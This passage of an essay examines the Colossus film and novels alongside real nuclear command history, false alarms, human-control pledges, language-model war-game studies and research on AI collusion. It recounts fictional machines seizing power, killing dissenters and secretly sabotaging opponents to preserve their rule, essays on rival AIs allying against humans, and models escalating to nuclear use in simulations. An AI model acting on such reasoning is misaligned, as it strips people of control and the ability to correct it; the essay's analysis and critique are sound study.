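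Forbin could have avoided disaster by keeping a way into the mountain. Even less might have been enough with HAL, the computer that Ower compares with AM. Ower thinks the designers' failure of insight showed most clearly when they didn't tell HAL that disconnection was reversible. Ellison's governments never face a single decision like that. They added "this element and that element" to their machines for the war, and each addition probably looked sensible to a country whose enemies were doing the same. Any of the three could have stopped digging, but only by accepting a disadvantage while the other two went on. Ending the war would have been safest, but they had built the computers to avoid doing that.

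Near the end, Ted himself blames the makers. He thinks people created AM "because our time was badly spent" and because they must have known unconsciously that AM could do it better. Jones's President holds a similar belief about Colossus.

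## The view that rule by the machine is worth accepting

Unlike AM, Colossus makes humanity an offer, and near the end of the film it argues on television that people should accept.

### The broadcast

Colossus makes Forbin introduce it, then gives an address that Sci-fi Interfaces' *Overview* (2019) reprints almost whole. It promises life to those who obey and death to those who don't. It says its makers built it to prevent war and that it has succeeded. Man has always been his own worst enemy, it says, but this will change, "for I will restrain man". After setting off the two warheads, it explains that it had to kill thousands to take control and so prevent millions of deaths later.

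Colossus promises to end famine, overpopulation and disease, and says that new machines, built under Forbin's supervision, will solve the mysteries of the universe. It predicts that people will complain of losing their freedom, but says that "freedom is an illusion" and that all they lose is the emotion of pride. It argues that domination by a machine hurts that pride less than domination by other people. Colossus expects people to defend it eventually out of self-interest, and to love it.

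The threat gives people a reason to obey Colossus but no reason to think it ought to rule. The rest of the speech tries to supply one. With its gaps filled in, the argument runs:

1. While rival governments hold nuclear weapons, they will probably fight a war with them one day, and it will kill many millions.
2. Colossus can prevent that war, and nothing gentler can.
3. Its rule costs far fewer lives than the war would.
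4. Without war, and with a better mind in charge, people will escape famine and disease and learn far more than they could alone.
5. People have always lived under rulers, and a machine without greed, vanity or favorites is a less humiliating ruler than another person.
6. People should therefore accept its rule.

### War without the machine

Colossus's takeover can save lives on average even if war is fairly unlikely. If a nuclear war would kill 500 million people and the takeover kills one million, the chance of war only has to be above one in 500. Chris Noessel makes a similar calculation on Sci-fi Interfaces. He estimates that war has killed between 150 million and a billion people throughout history, so for a machine that thinks in numbers, a million deaths to prevent another billion would be "a fantastic rate of return".

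In his Sci-fi Interfaces report card, he also complains that the film never acknowledges that the machine's rule is working. He thinks that no more soldiers will die in war, the risk of nuclear annihilation is gone, and America can spend 20 percent of its gross domestic product on something better. That figure is too high, since the United States spent about 8 percent on defense in 1970. His complaint about the film is fair, though, because Colossus is the only character who describes these benefits, and it does so just after killing thousands of people.

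But Colossus also says that it was forced to kill. Noessel replies that the real world survived the Cold War without a machine dictator. He credits public education, reason, some fearmongering, long diplomacy and Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who judged in 1983 that a warning of American missiles was false.

How much this proves depends on how large the danger was. The film came out 56 years ago. If the risk of nuclear war had been 5 percent a year since then, the chance of avoiding one would have been about 6 percent, so the yearly risk was probably lower. At 1.2 percent a year, the figure invented earlier for people in charge, the chance is about 51 percent, so survival is weak evidence against a risk of that size. Noessel is right that nobody needed a dictator to reach the present, but people may have been lucky, and Petrov's place on the list suggests that they were. A machine deciding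 in 1970 would have had to rely on the odds alone.

### When coercion might be rational

Noessel's case for coercion begins with climate change. He asks readers to think of the scientific community as a kind of superintelligence, since it knows more than any of its members. It has clearly warned of disaster and described what to do, yet many people and governments ignore or obstruct it. If it had an arsenal and judged its actions only by total suffering, it would have to consider whether a few attacks now were better than ages of misery later.

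He then asks whether a machine may harm an "unconsenting population" for a good end, and he lists similar cases that people already accept. A needle damages the skin to deliver medicine, families intervene when an addict is destroying himself, and anyone would snatch a toddler from a busy freeway, even if the child cried. Colossus may see humanity as the toddler and war as the traffic. It may also calculate that prisons would cost too much and leave a resistance alive, so it kills dissenters instead.

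Noessel doesn't want human rulers to use this argument. He thinks it is slightly more acceptable from a superintelligence because he presumes it foresees disasters better than people do, can test many plans before choosing one, and has no self-interest. The film gives little evidence for the first two assumptions. Data Skeptic, a podcast about artificial intelligence, points out that a machine trying to take over the world could have irrational beliefs or bad data, although it ought to check its plan for inconsistencies first. A ruler that sets impossible deadlines, as Colossus did for restoring the link, will punish obedient people along with rebels.

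Noessel also thinks Colossus should have explained itself, as a parent soothes a child after rescuing it. Colossus could have shown people the wars it foresaw and why milder plans would fail. People could then have found mistakes in its evidence, or agreed to disarm without anyone having to die.

### The people killed as examples

The toddler and the patient with the needle both benefit from what hurts them, but Colossus kills the people near the two missile silos to teach others a lesson, and only the survivors benefit. A person may accept pain now for their own later gain, but nobody can accept death on a stranger's behalf. John Rawls made the general objection in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), writing that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons".

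Colossus does tell people that the choice is theirs. Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that people who submit to a conqueror to save their lives have truly consented to his rule. On his view, most of the people Colossus addresses in the film could give it valid consent by obeying. But Colossus promises that those who obey will live, then kills thousands of people who have not disobeyed it and were never offered the choice. In the novel, the people of Los Angeles had also taken no part in the sabotage.

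Colossus could reply that nuclear deterrence already makes targets of people in Moscow and Texas without their consent. It could also argue that everyone would have agreed to the takeover beforehand, when nobody knew who would die. Suppose the takeover kills 10,000 of the 3.7 billion people alive in 1970, a risk of one in 370,000 for each. Suppose also that without it the chance of nuclear war over fifty years is 45 percent, as in the earlier example, and that the war would kill 500 million. Each person's chance of dying in the war is then about 6 percent, so almost anyone would choose the machine.

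This is a serious argument, but even if people would have agreed to the machine's rule, they never did. They would also have had to believe the figures, which Colossus never shows them. And they would surely have asked for conditions, such as a limit on whom the machine could kill and a way to end its rule, neither of which Colossus grants.

### Pride and Forbin's refusal

Colossus's remark about pride is more persuasive than it first sounds. A human dictator in effect tells his subjects that one human is worth more than the rest, and he usually enriches his friends. Under Colossus, presidents and farmworkers are equally powerless. Someone already living under a dictator in 1970 might have lost very little if Colossus had taken over.

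An American voter would also have lost self-government, which Colossus leaves out by comparing itself only with domination by other people. Voters can dismiss a president, and even dictators die. Colossus repairs and extends itself, so its subjects can't expect to outlive it. If Colossus calls freedom an illusion because nobody has free will, the same is true under a president and gives no reason to prefer a machine. If it means only that governments already control people, it exaggerates, since some governments control them far more than others.

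Forbin answers none of this. When Colossus tells him in the film that it will win respect, awe and love, he says "Never!" *Evil AI @ The Movies* comments that Colossus may get the first two, but that love is a lot to expect from a slave population. Noessel compares Forbin to an ant defying a person with a can of insect spray. Anderson's *Colossus* finds "a weary defeatism" in the ending, whereas Anne Hamilton, a reader on Goodreads' page for *The Fall of Colossus*, calls Forbin's defiance in the midst of catastrophe "the face of hope". Both are partly right, because Forbin can't stop Colossus from ruling him, but his approval is one of the few things it still can't get by force.

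In the novel, Forbin has less strength left. After the destruction of Los Angeles, he asks Colossus to kill him, and it answers with much the same prediction as in the film. The question mark in the book's final "Never?" shows that he means his refusal but doubts himself, since he could still change his mind after years of living with the machine.

### Asimov's gentler machines

Isaac Asimov imagined a much milder takeover twenty years before the film. In his story "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), four computers called the Machines run the economies of the four regions of the Earth, and war and unemployment have ended. Then small problems appear, such as a steel company producing too much and work on a Mexican canal falling two months behind. Stephen Byerley, who heads the world government, suspects that members of the anti-Machine Society for Humanity are ignoring the computers' instructions.

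Susan Calvin, a robot psychologist, tells Byerley that the Machines are causing the trouble deliberately. They follow a wider version of Asimov's First Law, under which they may not harm humanity or let it come to harm. They have concluded that losing them would harm humanity, so they arrange small failures that remove their opponents from their positions. Disobedience is useless, because once a Machine knows that an executive ignores its advice, it allows for that in its next answer. Byerley protests that mankind has lost its say in its own future. Calvin, who is pleased with the situation, replies that mankind never had a say, since economic forces, climate and war had always decided for it. Colossus makes nearly the same claim about freedom.

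Asimov's Machines remove people from their jobs rather than kill them, which casts doubt on Colossus's premise that nothing gentler would work. But they had an easier start, because people already relied on them to run the economy, while Colossus had missiles and no public trust. The Machines also keep their rule secret, partly to spare human pride. Forbin can at least refuse Colossus in words, whereas most people in Asimov's story don't know there is anything to refuse. Even Calvin can't tell what future the Machines are leading them toward.

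### Five years under Colossus

Jones tested the machine's promises in *The Fall of Colossus* (1974). Its opening chapter, available on BingeBooks, describes a world of 4,145,273,646 people without war, famine or armies. Colossus has used nuclear missiles on one or two centers of resistance, and most of mankind approved. It has also dealt with overpopulation by requiring any region that exceeds its permitted birth rate to hand over an equal number of its old, incurably ill or insane people "for disposal". Jones writes that this policy was "not excessively popular", but tolerable to anyone who wasn't old, ill or mad.

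Many people now worship Colossus. A movement called the Sect believes it is God and treats Forbin, Colossus's chief human representative, as a kind of pope. Jones's narrator thinks the Sect has a case, because Colossus is remote, all-powerful and just by its own laws, and there is solid evidence that it exists. Forbin finds the cult ridiculous. He suspects that Colossus tolerates the Sect because its members make good spies, who understand emotions that the machine can't.

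The machine's prediction about Forbin has largely come true. Colossus awes and fascinates him, and another Goodreads reviewer, Pam Baddeley, complains that he now loves the machine he hated in the first book. But approval of Colossus is poor evidence that it rules well, because it beheads people for anti-machine activity, which gives those who hate it good reason to keep quiet. Forbin's wife, Cleo Markham, loathes it and hides this even from him.

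Colossus gains knowledge, as it promised, but it learns about emotion by experimenting on people. Dellinger describes one test of whether an artist would give his life to save the *Mona Lisa*, which the artist does. When Colossus discovers that Cleo belongs to the Fellowship, the secret resistance, it sends her to a center on Tahiti, where a man rapes her repeatedly to test whether a captive will come to love her captor. Baddeley strongly objects that Jones presents this as fulfilling for a woman. Whatever Jones intended, the experiments weaken the machine's case more than the missiles do, because Colossus can't claim that the experiments prevent a war.

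The Fellowship succeeds only because radio messages from Mars tell its members how to attack Colossus. Forbin joins them after his wife's arrest. He collects a mathematical problem in New York, and Edward Blake, the Fellowship's leader, feeds it into the machine. Colossus breaks down while trying to warn Forbin of a threat from space. Blake immediately tries to seize power, threatening the world's capitals with the robot battleships Colossus had provided for public entertainment. His conduct is good evidence for the machine's view of what people do to one another.

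### The machine restored

In *Colossus and the Crab* (1977), the Martians arrive and demand half of Earth's oxygen to protect themselves from radiation. Losing it would kill about a quarter of humanity, roughly a billion people. Blake goes to Colorado, breaks into the mountain and restarts the original Colossus.

At first Colossus sides with the Martians. It calculates that the Sun will one day swallow Earth but not Mars, and that people will then need Mars as a refuge. Astronomers think this is more than five billion years away. As in the broadcast, Colossus accepts deaths now to save lives later, but this time it would sacrifice a quarter of the living. People who accepted its rule to escape a 6 percent chance of dying in a war would have made a terrible bargain.

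Colossus later finds that a compromise may be possible. Forbin, out of contact at sea, doesn't know this. He takes command of the old battleships and dies destroying the oxygen collector. Colossus and the Martians then agree to extract the oxygen slowly, so that human life can go on undisturbed. Colossus had recommended mass death before finding that a gentler solution was available.

SF Encyclopedia's *Jones, D F* complains that the sequels dilute the warning of the first book. They do revise it, since the man who led the resistance brings the machine back and Colossus regains a nuclear arsenal to deter an enemy, much as its makers first intended. But Earth was helpless partly because Colossus had abolished its armies. Noessel saw the same danger in the film, where a peaceful humanity might meet hostile aliens after forgetting how to fight. The trilogy makes a good case that people who have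 depended on Colossus can't safely remove it overnight, but a much weaker one that they should have accepted it in the first place.

In the last book, according to Dellinger, Colossus will remain humanity's guardian only until people learn enough to guard themselves. The earlier broadcast set no such limit. Colossus will presumably judge when they have learned enough.

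## Whether governments would give a machine launch authority

Colossus can dictate to governments only because a president gave it missiles and the authority to launch them. No public evidence shows that a real government has given a machine this authority. The Soviet Union came closest, though specialists disagree about how close it came.

### Perimeter

In the 1970s, Soviet planners worried that a surprise attack could kill the leaders in Moscow before they ordered retaliation. Soviet engineers built Perimeter in response, a system of rockets that carry radio transmitters instead of warheads. The rockets fly over the country's missile fields and broadcast the order to fire, which can get through even if bombs have cut every cable on the ground.

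Bruce Blair, an American specialist in nuclear command, interviewed Russians who had designed and operated the system. According to Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, the Soviet General Staff would activate it in a crisis by sending a radio station near Moscow part of the codes that unlock the missiles. The station could then act alone. If its instruments detected both nuclear explosions nearby and a break in contact with the General Staff, the station composed a launch order and sent it to the rockets, which launched automatically. In a test on November 13, 1984, one of these rockets relayed the order to a missile in Kazakhstan, which left its silo and flew to a target area in Kamchatka. Blair thought that the station needed a small team for "certain mechanical procedures" and that the rest was automatic.

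Pavel Podvig, who runs a research project on Russian nuclear forces, thinks people had a larger role. Podvig (2025) explains in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* that Soviet missiles in peacetime physically could not carry out a launch order. The leaders first had to send a preliminary command, which opened the channels for an order but did not launch anything. The same command allowed a reserve command post to order a launch if it confirmed nuclear explosions and the loss of both the leadership and the General Staff's main post. Podvig says nobody knows how much freedom the reserve post's operators would have had, but he believes someone still had to weigh the situation and decide.

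Podvig's best evidence that Perimeter was not fully automatic is a 1985 complaint by Oleg Belyakov, who headed the Central Committee's department for military industry. Belyakov wrote that a proposal for "a fully automated retaliatory strike system" had not received enough attention. Leaders would have switched the system on in a crisis, "with a notification to the adversary". Podvig's *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006) points out that a Central Committee official was seriously making the point of Kubrick's joke about the secret Doomsday Machine. Belyakov wrote after the 1984 test, and he would hardly have needed to ask for such a system if Perimeter had already been fully automatic. Podvig concludes that the leadership never gave the idea enough support and that Soviet forces never operated in this mode.

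| | Colossus | Perimeter according to Blair | Perimeter according to Podvig |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who turns it on | The President, once and for good | The General Staff | The national leadership |
| Who judges that an attack has happened | Colossus | Instruments | People at a reserve post, with an unknown degree of freedom |
| What has to happen before it fires | Whatever Colossus decides | Nuclear explosions and lost contact | Nuclear explosions and the loss of the leadership and main command post |
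| Who gives the order | Colossus | The apparatus | Someone in the chain of command |

Other descriptions don't settle the matter. RAND calls the Dead Hand an automated system that allows a launch without real-time commands from national leaders. That could describe a system with or without an officer in a bunker, since such an officer isn't a national leader. Engadget's *Hitting the Books*, an extract from a book on AI and security, says the decision would fall to "a lowly bunker officer" far junior to those who would normally make it.

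The blog post *Perimeter, again* quotes a *Wired* article in which two Soviet insiders said that Perimeter's designers wanted to restrain their own side. A leader who knows that retaliation will follow even if he dies can wait to see whether a warning is true. This would help explain why the Soviets kept Perimeter secret, since even a hidden system can reassure the leader who knows about it. Jones's President, by contrast, wants automatic retaliation in order to frighten the enemy.

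The Americans responded to the same fear by giving more people authority to launch. Blair writes that from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, certain American commanders could order nuclear retaliation themselves if they lost contact with the national leadership and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. Perimeter's conditions were almost the same. Both superpowers therefore prepared to let launch authority pass from their leaders, which makes Jones's President less absurd than many viewers have found him. But the Americans passed it to officers rather than to a machine, and the Soviets probably did too.

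### The false alarms of 1979 to 1983

Four well-documented alarms suggest what a machine with launch authority would have had to get right. The first three involved NORAD, the American and Canadian warning command inside Cheyenne Mountain.

| Date | What the machines reported | Cause | Who judged it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 9, 1979 | A mass Soviet missile attack | Test data in the live warning system | American officers, after other warning systems reported no launches |
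| June 3, 1980 | 2, then 200 missiles from submarines, and later 2,020 from land | A faulty chip | Officers at NORAD, whose sensors had detected nothing |
| June 6, 1980 | About 2,000 missiles from land | The same chip | Officers at NORAD |
| September 26, 1983 | Several missiles from the United States | Software that misread a satellite's signal | Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet duty officer |

The November alarm was the most convincing. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* recounts that the attack appeared at four command centers at once and had all the signs of an attempt to destroy America's bombers, missiles and command posts. At least ten fighters took off, as did the plane from which the president would command a nuclear war, without him on board. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), an audit for Congress, traced the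 alarm to test data that had accidentally got into the live system. NORAD built a separate site for testing software.

The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) connects this alarm with a story told by Robert Gates, later Secretary of Defense. At three in the morning, a military assistant called Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, to report the launch of 250 Soviet missiles. A second call raised the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling Carter when a third call told him that other warning systems showed no launches. He had let his wife sleep because he expected everyone to be dead in half an hour. Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, dates the call to June 3, 1980. The hour fits the June alarm, which began at about 2:25 a.m., but Gates also mentions an exercise tape, which fits the November alarm.

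The June alarm came from a message that NORAD sent constantly to check that its lines were working. The message had a space for the number of attacking missiles, normally filled with zeros, and a 46-cent chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos. Podvig (2023), in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, reconstructs what followed from declassified papers. Within two minutes, the Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, ordered its alert crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. NORAD reported an all clear a minute later, but the displays kept showing missiles, including 220 that had supposedly already landed. At 2:49 the Pentagon's duty officer raised the alarm to a higher level, and an airborne command post took off over the Pacific. The officers ended the alarm at 2:57, 32 minutes after it began, by which time real Soviet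 missiles would have arrived.

Three days later, while NORAD was trying to reproduce the fault, false missiles reappeared on the display. The Strategic Air Command again sent crews to their aircraft, although everyone involved had reason to distrust the display.

Petrov had a harder problem in 1983, because the false report came from the satellite system itself. His crew checked the equipment and software and found nothing wrong. He still reported a false alarm, because the satellite picture did not confirm a launch, he doubted that the Americans would launch a surprise attack with only a few missiles, and he knew the system was new and unreliable. Podvig thinks the usual story, in which Petrov saved the world, somewhat exaggerates the danger. Senior officers would probably have recognized the error anyway, and the most they could have done at once was send the preliminary command. Soviet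 procedure then called for waiting until nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet territory.

People reached the right answer in different ways in these cases, although the cases are often told as victories of human judgment over machines. Petrov's point about the small number of missiles would not have helped in November 1979, when the screens showed an all-out attack. Independent sensors exposed the American errors, and a computer could have made the same comparison faster. On June 3, 1980, a machine connected directly to NORAD's sensors would have detected no attack, but one that received only NORAD's messages would have registered 2,020 missiles. In 1983, a machine that relied on the satellite's software would have reported an attack, but one that waited for explosions, as Perimeter did, would have done nothing.

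The record also can't show that people are reliable enough. If officers misjudged half of all serious alarms, they would still get four right in a row about one time in sixteen. Other cases add a little evidence. In the mid-1970s a technical fault sent about thirty Soviet missile command centers an automatic order to go on alert, and according to Podvig only one obeyed. NORAD told Senate investigators that its equipment sent out false information two or three times a year, close to the invented figure of two false alarms in the earlier comparison of people with machines. Even a hundred such alarms without a mistaken launch would only show, with 95 percent confidence, that people err less than about 3 percent of the time, and the comparison assumed a rate thirty times lower.

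American officials drew different lessons from the false alerts. Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, warned President Carter to expect more of them but promised that "human safeguards" left no chance of an irreversible step. In 1985 the General Accounting Office told Congress that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions" during these incidents.

### Promises and a vote

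The United States has since put its preference for human control in writing. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon promised to keep a human in the loop for every action critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Congress adopted part of this commitment in the defense authorization act that became law in December 2024. Under the act, it is American policy that the use of AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out such a decision.

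The law is narrower than the review because it covers how officers carry out the president's decision but not the information he bases it on. It states a policy but sets no penalty. A 2023 bill from Senator Edward Markey and others would have denied federal money to any autonomous system that launched a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, but it did not become law.

On November 16, 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The agreement was unusual for rivals, but it was one sentence in a statement, without inspections or a definition of control. France and Britain have made a broader promise to maintain human control over actions critical to "informing and executing" their decisions, as well as the decisions themselves.

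A year later, the UN General Assembly took note of both promises in resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). It demanded that people keep control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. It also urged nuclear states to publish policies confirming that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". Such resolutions are not legally binding.

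The vote on December 1, 2025, was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the nine opposing states as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States. China, India and Pakistan abstained, so no nuclear-armed state voted in favor.

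Maÿlis Mennesson and Manoj Harjani, of the Singapore research school RSIS, summarize the stated objections to the resolution in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2026). Russia thought the nuclear states should discuss the subject among themselves before the Assembly took it up. The United States, Britain and France objected that the text did not address the possible benefits of AI for nuclear command, and China gave a similar reason for abstaining. Pakistan complained that the resolution did not cover risks beyond command systems or account for differences in how nuclear states run those systems and what they disclose.

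The United States, Britain and France had already promised human control over nuclear use, as had China, so these votes do not show support for a real Colossus. But the objecting governments' insistence on the benefits of AI in nuclear command suggests that they intend to use it there.

The Assembly also put the subject on the agenda of its next session, in the autumn of 2026. Diplomacy on autonomous weapons more broadly remained slow. Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported on November 21 that, after Russian opposition, governments had committed themselves to developing regulations by 2028, a weaker result than rights groups wanted. Rules on autonomous weapons would not necessarily cover the computers used to warn a president of an attack.

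### How advice can become a decision

A government could come close to Jones's premise without announcing it. It might first use AI to sort signals from radars and satellites, then to estimate whether they indicate an attack, and then to recommend a response. The president would still give the order and officers would still turn the keys. But if nobody can explain in time how the software reached its assessment, the president may be able to do little except agree.

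In Gates's story, the president has three to seven minutes to order retaliation. A similarly quick launch by Russia has become easier to imagine since 2020, when it reserved the right to use nuclear weapons if it receives reliable data that ballistic missiles are on their way. Podvig doubts that this has replaced the Soviet preference for waiting, but a leader who did fire on warning would be relying on his computers.

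Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine over better evidence. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave some volunteers a highly but not perfectly reliable computer aid for a simulated flying task. Those volunteers missed events that the aid did not flag. They also followed its wrong advice when their training and fully reliable instruments contradicted it. A similar mistake occurred in war in March 2003, when an American Patriot battery near Kuwait classified a returning British Tornado as an enemy missile. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they shot the plane down, killing both airmen.

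Podvig sees the same thing in June 1980. Officers at the lower command centers had some satellite and radar data of their own, which showed no attack, yet they gave great weight to a display of random numbers. Their checklists did not cover a computer displaying nonsense. He asks readers to imagine that the screen had shown a sophisticated AI program's assessment instead. Calling NORAD might not have helped if nobody there knew how the program worked either.

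A very accurate program makes this problem worse in one way. In 1979 and 1980, between 1,500 and 2,000 events a year led American officers to confer about a possible missile. Suppose an AI program examines 2,000 such events a year, mistakes one in 10,000 for an attack, and detects 99 percent of real attacks. If the chance of a real attack is 1 percent a year, the program will raise a false alarm about once every five years and a true one about once a century. Only about 5 percent of its alarms would be real, but an officer who has worked with it for four years may never have seen it make a mistake.

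The best argument for using such tools is that they can compare reports from different sensors in a second. With the same figures, if a second sensor of a different kind confirms 99 percent of real attacks but only 1 percent of the program's false alarms, an attack that both report has about an 83 percent chance of being real. That is far better than 5 percent, though still not good enough to start a nuclear war on. On June 3, 1980, software could have shown that the missiles on the display matched nothing on any sensor, which would have saved half an hour of confusion. After that alarm, NORAD reduced the risk through more automation, by improving the automatic error checks on its outgoing messages.

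Faster analysis can also leave a president more time to think. AI might find a pattern in satellite images that tired analysts would miss, or flag a supposed attack that looks like a training exercise. People can judge poorly at three in the morning, as the Strategic Air Command's second rush to its aircraft suggests.

Whether such software helps depends on what it is allowed to do. A program that can flag an alarm as doubtful but never raise one itself would have helped in all four cases. Its weakness is that an enemy might manipulate it into dismissing a real attack. RSIS warns that someone could corrupt a system's training data so that it ignores particular threats, and that such systems are hard to test because real data is scarce. But for a country with submarines that can retaliate later, a missed warning is much less dangerous than a mistaken launch. A program that combines data from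 every sensor into one confident verdict is a worse idea, because it removes the independent evidence that exposed the American errors.

### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have begun to test language models, the systems behind chatbots, in imaginary wars to see what advice they might give leaders. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. Kenneth Payne of King's College London has since run longer games with newer models.

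In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games in all. On every turn, both players assessed the situation and predicted the other's move. Each then announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The thirty possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced a player's choice with a more violent one, and only that player was told it was an accident.

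At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games (95 percent). In the exception, GPT-5.2 played itself for forty turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signaling. Three games reached all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose it deliberately in one. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a slightly lower level of escalation, and an accident raised it to all-out war. In more than 300 turns, no model chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up, which ranged from a small concession to surrender.

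Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behavior the most. In open-ended games it rarely used nuclear weapons and lost to both rivals. When the scenario set a time limit, it used them in every game and won three quarters of the time. In one game it held back for 18 turns, then launched a large nuclear strike on the next, which an accident turned into all-out war. Payne infers from this that a model's caution in one setting is poor evidence of caution in another. That matters for nuclear command, where decisions nearly always have a deadline.

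The games are much weaker evidence about what would happen in a real crisis. Payne calls his scenarios "deliberately artificial" and writes that no one proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. The models were playing to win. Their instructions described one leader as unpredictable and told some players that an opportunity might not come again. A model that behaves ruthlessly under those instructions may be playing the part it was given. Payne also admits that he can't fully separate the effect of a deadline from the rest of the scenario, because only certain scenarios had deadlines.

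Payne's tournament had no human players for comparison. He cites a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues, in which models acted more aggressively than national security experts in an imagined crisis between the United States and China. However, that study used a different game and older models. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) has since extended this kind of testing to arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons.

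Above all, the games don't test the first job Colossus does, which is to judge whether an attack is under way. Payne's games always told the models that they were in a crisis and had them choose a response. None had to decide whether 2,020 missiles on a screen were real. A model could show restraint in his tournament and still misjudge a false alarm like the one Petrov faced, or escalate in the tournament and judge the alarm correctly.

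### What would settle the question

To match Jones's premise, a state would need a system that can fire without a human decision and that its leaders cannot switch off. Perimeter probably could not fire without a human decision, and as far as anyone has shown, Soviet leaders could switch it off under both accounts.

For Russia, the most useful evidence would be the current rules for the reserve command post. If its officers can stop a launch by refusing to send the order, then people hold launch authority, even if they are junior. If the order goes out anyway once the instrument readings agree, Blair was right and the officers only maintain the equipment. Researchers could learn this from former operators or from documents that Moscow has not released. Evidence from the 1980s would not be enough, because Russia may have changed the system since.

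Published promises from the United States and the other nuclear states are a start, but they don't show how much of a decision software has already made. Inspectors could test this in exercises. They might secretly feed a false attack into a warning system that uses AI, then record how many officers reject it, how long they take and what evidence they use. If nine in ten accept the false warning, human review adds little. The inspectors would also need to know whether officers can still see the raw sensor data and whether any have been reprimanded for doubting the computer.

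No government is likely to let its rivals watch such a test. It could show them the officers and the keys, but it would struggle to prove that no hidden connection bypasses both. A government's silence is also weak evidence that it has not automated its launch decisions. The Soviets kept Perimeter secret, although a government that automates retaliation to frighten its enemies has a reason to tell them. A government that had gradually come to obey its software might not realize that it had handed over the decision.

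## Whether machines built by rivals would act together

Even a government that never gives a computer launch authority could lose control of events if its military systems agreed to cooperate with the enemy's. Colossus and Guardian begin cooperating almost as soon as they are connected. Researchers can now partly test whether real machines would do the same by running experiments on groups of AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps on their own.

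*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) identifies three ways groups of AI agents can go wrong. Miscoordination is when agents with the same goal fail to work together, and conflict is when agents with different goals fail to cooperate. Collusion is when agents cooperate where people wanted them to compete, as when two sellers' programs keep prices high. The paper reports that such groups were still rare in early 2025, but some already traded assets worth millions of dollars or recommended actions to commanders in battle.

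Colossus and Guardian collude in a stronger sense than the sellers' programs do. A program that helps fix prices still makes money for the company that runs it, at the customers' expense. Colossus and Guardian act together for their own ends, against the governments they are supposed to serve. We have a lot of evidence that AI systems cooperate with each other, but much less that they cooperate against their own operators.

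### Why they might

*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* is an online essay about machines that want different things from people and from one another. It describes an imaginary tribe visited by two industrial nations that hate each other. A clever member of the tribe offers to help one nation trap the other. But the two nations meet many times between each of his meetings with them, and they share a history and assumptions that he knows nothing about. They work out what he is doing, make each other better offers than he can, and divide his land. They can do this without liking each other, as long as they negotiate faster with each other than with him.

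The film is an extreme case of this. Colossus and Guardian exchange more in an hour than their makers could read in a year, so a president who wanted to bargain with Guardian would be unable to keep up with the machines' conversation.

The essay also gives two reasons that are more technical. Very capable machines might come to reason in similar ways because some methods work better than others, and each could then predict what the others would do. They might also be able to inspect one another's code and build a joint successor whose goals are a weighted mixture of their own. People could not join that agreement if they could neither write their own goals into the successor nor check that somebody else had done so. The larger machine that World Control plans to build on Crete looks a little like such a successor, although viewers never learn whose goals it will have.

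History is less one-sided than the story of the tribe. The Iroquois kept Britain and France competing for their support for decades, and lost most of that advantage only when Britain drove France out of Canada. A reader who replied to the essay argued that if machines all want power for different purposes, they are rivals of each other as much as of people, and those that partly share human goals might side with humanity against the rest.

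Training, however, may make AI systems more likely to act together. *Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like*, another online essay, argues that it is unnatural to expect AI systems to cooperate with people but not with each other, especially as developers now train them to work together on large programming jobs. Rival developers also train their models on much of the same public text, so an American and a Chinese model may have more in common than two secret military computers of the 1960s would have had.

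### Drexler's case against collusion

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, thinks people can make collusion a losing strategy even for selfish machines. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky urged him to publish the idea around 1990, and Drexler's *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025) is a recent version of it. Drexler objects to treating "the AIs" as a single side. He would divide a large task among many systems. Some would propose plans, others would compete to find faults in them, and people would choose. Other systems would then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, and separate systems would check the work.

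Drexler argues that collusion is easiest when there are few participants, they resemble each other, they can communicate freely, and they meet repeatedly and can see what the others do. It is also easier if the scheme can survive a few defections and everyone knows these conditions hold. Drexler would reverse each condition. His systems would be numerous, with different training and opposing tasks, and would communicate only through a few limited channels. Each would answer one question at a time without remembering the last. A plot would need every system acting as a critic to stay quiet, and any of them could gain by exposing it.

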